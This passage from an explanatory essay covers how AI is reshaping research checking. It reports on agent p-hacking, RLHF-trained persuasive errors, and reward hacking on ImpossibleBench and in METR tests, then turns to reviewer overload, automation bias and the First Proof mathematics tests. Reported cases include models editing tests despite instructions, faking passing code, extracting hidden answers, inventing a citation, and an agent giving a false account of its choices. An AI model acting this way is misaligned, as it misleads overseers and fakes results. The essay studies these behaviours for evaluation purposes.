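Both systems date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested current models on statistics. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is 0.05 or less, so a sound test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when there is no real effect.

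The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers gave the data to coding agents and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

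Each analysis was sound on its own. On fresh data, the programs that GPT-6-Luna had written gave false alarms only 4% to 6% of the time. The problem was choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Nine outcomes at two dates allow 18 tests, and an agent can run more by varying the subgroup and the other variables in the model. About 76 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 98% of the time.

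Gunsilius and colleagues estimate this kind of selection by rerunning the agent on random parts of the data. They divide these samples into those where the original analysis looks at least as good as it first did and those where it looks worse. Let *a* be the share of reruns in which the agent chooses that analysis again on the favourable samples, and *b* the share on the others. The corrected value is then

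*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often on both kinds of sample, *a* equals *b* and the *p*-value stays the same. If it chooses the analysis mostly when the result looks good, the corrected *p*-value is larger.

In one application, GPT-6-Luna looked for the most compelling finding about immigration and public support for welfare. It tried six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", with *p* = 0.0123. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 reruns on favourable samples and in 32 of 500 on the others, so the corrected *p*-value is about 0.03, which is still significant but weaker evidence than the agent had reported. In its log, the agent described the additional regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". An agent's account of its own reasons is therefore poor evidence of how it chose an analysis, and rerunning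 the agent on changed data is a much better test.

On the simulated trials, the correction cut the false alarm rate from 98% to about 5%, but it also made real effects harder to find. When the researchers added an effect that a test chosen in advance would have detected 79% of the time, the corrected test detected it about 50% of the time.

The instruction probably contributed to these results. A person whose manager asked for one compelling finding might well search in the same way, and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes researchers who try one reasonable analysis after another until something is significant. But the prompt also included instructions to explain the choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was, and nobody asked for a significant result. The agents treated a small *p*-value as a sign of a good finding, but it isn't one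 when it results from this kind of search.

### Training that makes errors more persuasive

When a person checks the work, a system can score well by being convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the first model to score well on the predictions.

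The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. For the programs, passing the two easiest tests stood in for human judgement. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

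Approval of the answers rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the training signal, and approval of the programs by 14. Correctness barely improved. In one version of the question-answering experiment, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. This is the same effect as the rise from 5% to 20% in the arithmetic above, but here the researchers measured it in human checkers.

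The evaluators' comments help explain how this happened. The trained model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with subtly flawed arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The training rewarded approval, which persuasive mistakes also earned, even though nobody had instructed the model to mislead anyone and deception itself was not rewarded.

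The percentages apply to two small models, now several years old, and to people working under a strict time limit. Specialists with a week to read a proof would presumably do better. But the mechanism does not depend on these models or the time limit, and researchers have since found something similar when the reviewer is a language model.

### Tests that only a rule-breaker can pass

It is usually hard to tell whether a system passed a test properly, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes programming tasks to make a proper pass impossible. For example, a task might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers but include a test that requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A program that follows the description fails that test, so any program that passes must have departed from the description.

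They started from 349 SWE-bench tasks, which are real repairs to large software projects, and 103 short puzzles from LiveCodeBench. They made two impossible versions of each task, one by changing a single expected answer and the other by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed answer. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that gave the required wrong answer only in the tested case.

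Language models that reviewed the successful attempts caught 86% to 89% of the rule-breaking on the puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the larger repairs. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the wrong behaviour as compatibility with older software, and the reviewing model accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Claude made up the excuse or misunderstood the task.

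*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* argues that such artificial tasks only show whether models can exploit a bad specification. That is a fair reason not to treat 76% as the rate in ordinary work, where most tasks have a proper solution, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is limited to impossible tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), another programming benchmark, reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

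### One model, three estimates

Rule-breaking on ordinary tasks can make a system's ability very hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tests include over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

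METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's performance depends heavily on how it treats these attempts.

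| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The lowest may be unfair to the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had tried. The highest gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out seems neutral, but it removes all the data on several of the long tasks that tell METR most about an advanced model. From other test scores and the general trend, METR believes that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

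### Inability, an unclear task or a learned habit

A system may cheat a test for at least three reasons: it may be unable to do the task, it may have misunderstood what people wanted, or its training may have taught it to aim for the score. More than one of these can apply to the same attempt. Changing the instruction reveals more about the reason than making the checker stricter does. A stricter checker shows how much of a score depended on the gap in the old one, but little about why the system cheated. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, for example, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, as expected under any of the three explanations.

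| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot do the task | Give it an accepted way to stop | It stops instead of breaking the rules |
| The task is unclear | State that the description matters more than the test | It follows the description |
| It has learned to aim for the score | Make both changes, but leave the gap open | It still exploits the gap |

Zhong and colleagues made both changes. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 broke the rules in 92% of cases under a loose instruction, but in only 1% under a strict one that told it to stop if a test was faulty and not to shape the code to fit. The puzzles were equally impossible under both instructions, so inability cannot explain the difference. Much of the behaviour evidently arose because the loose instruction left it unclear which of two conflicting demands to follow. An unclear task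 does not explain everything, however, because OpenAI's o3 still broke the rules in 33% of cases under the same strict instruction.

On the software repairs, GPT-5 still broke the rules 54% of the time under a strict instruction. The models received an error message after each failed submission and had to keep trying, which rewarded finding some way to pass. When the researchers let models end the attempt by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The rule-breaking that remains when models have clear instructions and can hand the task to a person is the best evidence of a learned habit.

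Another reason difficulty is a poor explanation is that models broke the rules more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. This may be because even a shortcut through a complicated project requires understanding the project first.

Giving different systems the same task also helps. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had Claude Code and Codex improve the same score on Quran recitation data, each in three runs of up to an hour. Codex wrote memorised answers into its programs and reached an average error of 0.007, while Claude Code did not and reached 0.078. Anyone who looked only at the score would have picked a program that relied on memorised answers. Both systems could have exploited the same gap in the check, so a gap alone does not determine what a system will do. Three runs each are too few to say much about the two products in general.

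Biases can also change quickly between model versions. Gunsilius and colleagues told agents to adopt a view for or against immigration before analysing the welfare data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant results that supported their view. None did with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. But GPT-6-Luna also reported significant effects in 98% of the trials with no effects, so the disappearance of one bias is weak evidence that others are gone.

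### Whether saving people work is the goal

None of these experiments varied how much work a person would save, so none directly tests the literal claim that AI systems distort results to save people work. They do show what each system was optimising: speed for Sakana's kernels, approval for Wen and colleagues' models, and test scores for the AI scientist systems. When Agent Laboratory replaced its benchmark with invented data, the reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping, which would save computing time rather than human effort.

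The option to flag a task is the closest thing to a test of whether systems distort results to save people work. Flagging creates work by passing the problem to a person, so a system that aimed to spare people work would have a reason to avoid it. Yet GPT-5 and o3 broke the rules far less often once they had the option, which is evidence against the literal claim for those two models. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.1, which changed less, although a habit of aiming for the score would explain its smaller change just as well.

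Saving human effort matters more in the choice of checker. Wen and colleagues note that expert judgements made without a time limit are too expensive for large-scale training, so developers use quick ratings or a model that imitates them. Sakana relied on an automatic scorer, and outsiders found the scorer's faults by running the kernels themselves. In both cases people saved work by accepting an easier check, and the system then found the errors that the check let through.

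## When people check less because the system does more

Results can become less reliable even if an AI system never games a check and its error rate stays the same. These systems have made candidates easy to produce, but a person still needs about as long as before to check one. When more candidates arrive, reviewers have to let a queue build up or spend less time on each.

Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a month and receives four papers. Each paper gets 10 hours, enough for the reviewer to catch 80% of serious errors. If eight papers arrive instead, each gets 5 hours, and the reviewer might catch only 55%. If 10% of papers contain a serious error, the reviewer goes from passing a faulty paper about once a year to passing one about every three months, so doubling the number of papers more than quadruples the number of undetected errors.

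### The length of the queue

OpenAI's October release shows how long such a queue can be. Checking 700 manuscripts at an assumed 40 expert hours each would take 28,000 hours, or about 15 working years at the table's 1,850 hours per year. The total changes in proportion to the hours assumed per manuscript.

| Hours per manuscript | Hours for 700 manuscripts | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,500 | 2 |
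| 20 | 14,000 | 8 |
| 40 | 28,000 | 15 |
| 100 | 70,000 | 38 |

When Lean has checked a proof, five hours might be enough to compare a short formal statement with the written claim. One mathematician spent a hundred hours on Carolyn Dean's supposed proof about the Jacobian conjecture and still missed the flaw. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that many of the October papers are over 100 pages long, so 40 hours may be too few for those. Manuscripts in the same group share material, which would reduce the total time. According to *« De la pure folie »* (2026), some academics needed nearly an hour just to go through the contents and abstracts.

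Seven hundred specialists could finish the 28,000 hours of checking in a week, but a topologist can't take over from a number theorist. The few people who can judge a given manuscript also have their own research to do. Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty manuscripts in his field, and checking them at 40 hours each would take him about eight months.

AI research also has a queue of papers waiting for review. Landymore reports in *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from under 10,000 in 2020 to over 21,500 in 2025, and that the organisers now rely on PhD students to help review them. Part of this growth comes from the field's popularity rather than from AI-written papers, but reviewers still have to read every submission.

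### Accepting wrong advice

People who check a result may still defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to 46%.

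The study is small and did not use a language model. Wen and colleagues did use one, and their evaluators often accepted its wrong answers even before training made it more persuasive.

Relying on AI can also weaken the skills that checking requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments in which Shen and Tamkin had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and didn't make them significantly faster on average. An expert reviewing work in a familiar field might lose much less, but someone who learns a field this way may later be the only person available to check an AI system's work in it.

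### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how checking changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

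Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total output rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
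| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number that received a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65. People at the company were therefore doing more careful reviewing, but on a much smaller share of the pull requests.

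He and colleagues looked for damage and found little. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. They also note that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review becomes lenient or automatic.

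The steady rate of reversals is better evidence, but it only covers faults that somebody noticed. Faulty software often crashes or annoys a customer, so someone notices. A false lemma or a badly chosen statistical test may cause no visible trouble for years, so a research group that reviewed its work this lightly would have less reason to be reassured.

The company did not assign AI tools at random. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold, but they call even this estimate uncertain. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may see smaller gains.

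The reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. Once the researchers adjusted for author, month and size, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and after June 2025 they drew about 9% more comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the AI-assisted open-source changes it studied were closed without explicit review. At the company, at least, the problem looks more like overload than misplaced trust. If so, warning reviewers to be sceptical of AI would help less than giving them more time or fewer changes to review.

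### Thinking that one understands

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that even accurate AI tools may lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. They consider four jobs scientists hope to give AI: summarising the literature, generating data that would be hard to collect, analysing large datasets, and judging papers and proposals.

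Psychologists have found that people depend on what others know and easily mistake knowledge they can consult for knowledge they have. Messeri and Crockett expect the same to happen with AI tools. A scientist whose model predicts protein shapes well may feel able to explain why proteins fold as they do. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. And they may treat a tool as objective, although its training data and its developers' choices favour some views over others. If most laboratories come to rely on the same few tools, fewer people will be able to notice what the tools miss.

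This is a well-supported argument by analogy, but Messeri and Crockett did not measure the understanding of scientists who use AI. Shen and Tamkin's result supports part of it, since the developers they studied understood less. An illusion also requires people to overestimate how well they understand something. Researchers could test for that by asking scientists how well they understand an AI-assisted result, then having them explain it without the tool.

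One reply is that human checking was never very good, and machines can also remove human errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses a language model to find mistakes in published AI papers, and argues that overloaded reviewers can miss subtle errors in logic, mathematics or the reporting of experiments. Lean is a stronger example, because it checks the last step of a long proof as strictly as the first. This reply answers the worry about errors well, but it only partly answers Messeri and Crockett, because a scientist can have a correct result and still not understand it.

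Another reply is that scientists can use the time they save for better checks, though the software company's reviewers mostly did not. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company had set a target for output but none for review. A laboratory that rewards careful checking might get a different result.

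### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Some evidence supports the worry about unexplored hypotheses. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao and colleagues compared natural scientists who used AI with those who did not. The AI users published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics.

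This suggests that a choice can be good for each scientist and bad for science. If AI works best on questions with plenty of data, each scientist gains by moving towards them, and fewer people study the questions without data. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, since ambitious scientists may both publish more and adopt new tools sooner. Their study also covers earlier kinds of machine learning, so it is weak evidence about today's agents.

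A 5% narrowing is modest, and other effects could offset it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the net effect on creativity theoretically ambiguous, because AI may make it easier to search close to known ideas while discouraging more distant searches. OpenAI's October results cover many branches of mathematics, which is evidence against a simple narrowing, but most of the questions they answer had already been posed. The mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration fear that researchers will chase topics that suit the tools and neglect other problems, according to Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Neglect would also affect checking, because a field with fewer researchers has fewer people who can review its results.

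### How mathematicians received the October release

Mathematicians who praised the release were mostly praising its theorems. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics and surpassed even the Navier–Stokes result, Infobae reports. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a person who had proved the result on the Riemann zeta function would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford counted dozens of remarkable results.

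Many of the complaints were about the texts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better.

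These views are compatible, since a badly written paper can contain a great theorem. In *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* (2026), Terence Tao similarly accepts that many of the AI laboratories' results are formalised and can therefore count as correct, but says the hurried, cryptic papers make it hard for mathematicians to learn from them. Bad writing also makes the queue longer, because each manuscript takes more hours to check. If the specialists give up, as Lee's colleague did, nobody checks the manuscript.

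A deeper disagreement is about what mathematics is for. In September more than two dozen leading mathematicians signed an open letter, and thousands of others have since added their names. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that the signatories see solving problems as only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. On this view, 372 correct answers that nobody understands would achieve little. Someone who needs to use a theorem would disagree, though both sides could accept the same Lean proof.

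In its statement urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, the Association for Human Mathematics went further. It denied that the release advances the subject and called publishing over 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not scholarship, The Indian Express reports. A boycott could pressure OpenAI to publish fewer, clearer papers. It could also deprive the company of the specialists best able to find errors before publication, though they could still read the manuscripts afterwards.

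There could also be fewer people able to check future releases if early-career mathematicians leave the field. Tristan Buckmaster, who was in dispute with OpenAI over Navier–Stokes, said that the release had wiped out the research programmes of some early-career mathematicians, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

### Sampling, rotation and readable explanations

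When nobody can check everything, checking a random sample thoroughly is usually better than skimming the whole. Checking 35 of the 700 manuscripts at 40 hours each would take 1,400 hours, or about nine months of one person's work. If 10% of the manuscripts had serious errors, the sample would include at least one faulty manuscript about 97% of the time. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 30%. A sample gives a rough idea of how reliable the collection is, but it misses most of the faulty manuscripts, so anyone who wants to use a particular theorem still has to check it.

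Bodkin and colleagues propose spot-checking people's understanding of their work as well as their results. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors pick a piece of work at an AI company, and the people responsible have to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Audits take up time on both sides, and a stoppage could do the company far more harm, which gives staff a reason to keep understanding their work.

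Nobody has yet shown that these audits work. Bodkin and colleagues' best support is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The audits also test whether a team understands an argument, not whether the argument is true, and a team can fully understand a faulty argument.

Organisations can also rotate reviewers so that no one keeps approving the same system's work. A newcomer is not used to the system being right and may question steps that a regular reviewer no longer notices. But newcomers need time to learn the background, and some specialities have too few experts to rotate. If learning the background takes 10 hours per manuscript, it adds 7,000 hours to the 28,000. Rotation could plausibly help, but none of the studies above tested it. A company like the one He and colleagues studied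 could test it cheaply by assigning reviewers at random and planting known faults in the work.

Requiring a readable explanation moves work from the readers to whoever publishes the result. If a clear write-up takes 40 hours and saves each reader 10, it saves time overall once more than four people read it. The simplified proof that nine mathematicians wrote for the unit distance result shows that this can work, though those writers were experts. If a model writes the explanation, the text may be easier to read but its mistakes harder to find, as Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests. It is therefore safer to require that a named person can defend the explanation under questioning.

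OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases, according to Fakti.bg. It will also pay for workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand the October results, but Infobae reports that the company has given no dates.

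## Setting up a fair test in advance

Someone who checks a sample of 35 of 700 finished manuscripts can estimate how many contain errors, but not how many problems the system failed to solve or how much help it had. Those facts are hard to recover afterwards, but easy to record if somebody plans the test before giving the system its first question.

### The decisions in order

1. State a claim that could fail. "AI can do research mathematics" is too vague, because one success would seem to confirm it and supporters could blame any failure on the particular model. "This system proves at least 30% of unpublished lemmas in number theory, with one attempt and $100 for each" could turn out to be false. (A lemma is a smaller result that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one.) The testers should also decide beforehand which scores would count against the claim.
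2. Choose questions whose answers the system cannot have seen. In a retrospective test, people already know the answers but may not have published them. Graders then know that each question has an answer, but a success is not new knowledge. In a prospective test, nobody knows the answers. A success would be a discovery, but a failure is hard to interpret because the question may be too hard for anyone. If the claim is about a success rate, the questions should also be a random sample. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes this approach and tests models on conjectures drawn at random from recent papers.
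3. Fix the model, the tools, the number of attempts and the budget. A harness is software that calls a model many times, splits up the problem and checks the work, and the same model can do much better in one harness than in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore gives the harness and the cost along with the score, which was 62.7% for $26,000 on the organisation's Standard harness.
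4. Let the testers run the system. If the developer runs it, outsiders can't tell whether staff gave hints or repeated failed attempts. The developer's servers may still receive the questions, so the testers need an agreement that the company won't keep them.
5. Blind the graders, so that they don't know which system wrote an answer. Otherwise a famous name may make them more lenient or more suspicious.
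6. Plant tasks that a system can pass only by cheating. ImpossibleBench did this with programming tests that contradicted the task description. In a mathematics test, the testers could leave a file on the machine that looks like the answer key but contains a wrong number. A system that returns this number has almost certainly read the file.
7. Publish every failure. Without the failures, readers can't tell 2 successes in 3 attempts from 2 in 300. The testers should promise this before they see any results, and release the prompts and logs that mathematicians ask companies to disclose.
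8. Include a comparison. The testers could give the same questions to specialists who have a search engine and a fixed amount of time. If the specialists solve 1 question in 10, a system that solves 6 is remarkable. If they solve 9, it is not.

No test of AI on research mathematics has met all of these conditions. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, has come closer with each round.

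### First Proof's first batch

On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contributors had already answered each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and that no answer had appeared online or in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form, which fixed them in advance without revealing them, and released them on February 13.

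The questions were not completely secret, because the team had chosen the ten by trying about twenty on Google's and OpenAI's models. They switched off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, and both could keep them longer in some circumstances. The team did not call the set a benchmark, because ten questions were too few and they had not specified how to grade the answers.

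Kolda reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini solved 2 of the 10 questions when the organisers gave them one attempt at each. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* notes that the models produced confident proofs for all ten. OpenAI spent a week on the questions with a model it was still training. It variously counted five or six of the resulting proofs as probably correct, depending on whether it included problem 2, and mathematicians soon found a possible gap in at least one of the six.

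The rules did not allow mathematical input from people. OpenAI said its supervision was limited but acknowledged that "we sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts" (quoted in the introduction to Kolda's essay). Such suggestions are a form of mathematical help. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, conceded that its methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

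The gap between 2 and 5 or 6 therefore has several possible explanations. OpenAI had a newer model, more attempts and some human guidance, and experts it had chosen gave the first verdict. Nobody can tell from the two scores how much each factor contributed.

Even if a question's answer is unpublished, the literature may still contain another way to reach it. Both models the organisers tested solved Kolda's own question, the tenth, using a published technique that was not in her solution, and neither cited a source. The two answers were so similar that she became suspicious, and she eventually found the source herself.

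### What the second batch changed

According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found some proofs from the first batch nearly impossible to check and had little idea how much people had guided the systems. They set up a foundation and redesigned the test. The table draws mainly on *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

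| | First batch, February 2026 | Second batch, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proofs | About 5 pages | Up to 8 pages |
| Systems | Any, including unreleased ones | Public models, alone or in an open-source harness |
| Who ran them | The participants | The organisers |
| Time | About a week | 24 hours, with no further input |
| Human help | Not checked | Almost certainly none |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees for each answer |
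| Records | Whatever participants shared | All answers, costs, logs and referee reports |

Each contributor also wrote a statement in advance about how new the argument was, how the proof worked and how hard the problem had been, which makes it possible to check expectations against results. Richard Schwartz had already solved the problem of how short a paper Möbius band can be, and he contributed a variant of it. He predicted that a system would have to find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt its proof to the new setting. Three systems passed, all by adapting his proof. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang gave a sufficiently advanced system a 40% to 50% chance of completing the last step of their problem correctly, but no system did.

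The organisers started a fresh cloud computer for each system, gave it the ten problems in one file and collected the results within 24 hours. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the answers, which were labelled with random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. The referees could rate an answer essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Revisions counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make them without anyone reviewing the correction. Referees could not rate a correct, comprehensible answer below "minor revisions" for missing citations or bad writing.

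The next table counts answers in the top two categories as passes.

| System | Main model | Passes out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 (estimate) |

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as six or seven, because some answers fell close to the threshold. Technical faults may also have lowered two systems' scores. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because of errors at OpenAI's end, and the organisers think it would plausibly have passed, since the model it relies on passed on its own. Faults during the run also corrupted some of Momus's work.

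The systems submitted 39 answers, of which 17 passed, and together solved seven different problems. On one, about a random version of the heat equation, ProofCouncil found a correct argument that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. Other answers were much worse than they looked. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to what it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by the person who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Referees found that the answers often covered routine steps in great detail and skimmed over the hardest ones, which is a good reason to use specialists as graders.

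The claim being tested should specify a budget, because a system may do better simply by spending more. ProofCouncil spent about 27 times as much as the plain model and passed one more problem, or two with the benefit of the doubt. The organisers gave the plain model only one attempt at each problem, so the results don't show whether the harness or the extra spending made the difference. To find out, they would have had to give the plain model 27 attempts at each problem and some way of choosing among them.

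The choice of problems probably made the scores lower than they would be for research lemmas in general. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems after an AI system found a quick route through the literature, and the public models solved none of the remaining ten. This is a sensible way to exclude easy questions, but it means the score of 6 out of 10 is for problems that several models had already failed to solve.

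Limiting the test to public models also meant that the result was not an upper limit on what AI systems could do in June 2026. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that the rule excluded Google's Aletheia, a system designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge student who works on Erdős problems, would have liked to see such models tested. The organisers' choice was still right for their purpose, which was to tell mathematicians what they could use themselves.

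The headline of Castelvecchi's article is misleading in another way. The organisers accepted only problems that people had already solved, so people were bound to score 10 out of 10. A fair comparison would give the problems to other specialists who had not seen them. The contributors' own estimates suggest that the results might be uneven. Sucharit Sarkar and his colleagues needed a few hours for their problem, whereas Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy worked on theirs for four or five months.

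### The third batch

The organisers tested five systems on ten new problems between October 2 and 5, 2026, and published the results on October 14. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages. Referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

Wrong answers now received negative scores, to encourage systems to return nothing when they had no proof. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, answering raises the expected score only when the system is more than 50% likely to be right.

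*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists how many problems each system answered correctly. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, got 9 right, and Astra alone got 7. MerLean, another academic harness, got 4. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, got 3, and Humanize, built on the downloadable model Kimi K3, got none. Siege left five of the ten problems blank, so it was right on 3 of the 5 it answered. Someone who can't check the answers would want to know how often a system is right when it does answer, as well as its total.

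First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than before, giving ProofCouncil seven in June. Costs fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's.

Ten problems are too few to measure the improvement precisely. A score of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 76%, and a score of 7 out of 10 with a rate from about 40% to 89%. The problems also changed between rounds, so the true improvement could be much larger than two problems in ten, or close to zero. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes First Proof as probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but adds that it has not run long enough to extrapolate from meaningfully. The next batch is due in January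 2027 and will test downloadable models separately.

The same problems become a weaker test once the organisers have published the answers. *Continual Graph Memory* ran its own system, Ansatz, on the third batch without internet access, and a second language model compared the results with the published answers. These grades measure only whether the final statement matches, not whether the proof works, so they aren't comparable with the referees' scores.

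### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

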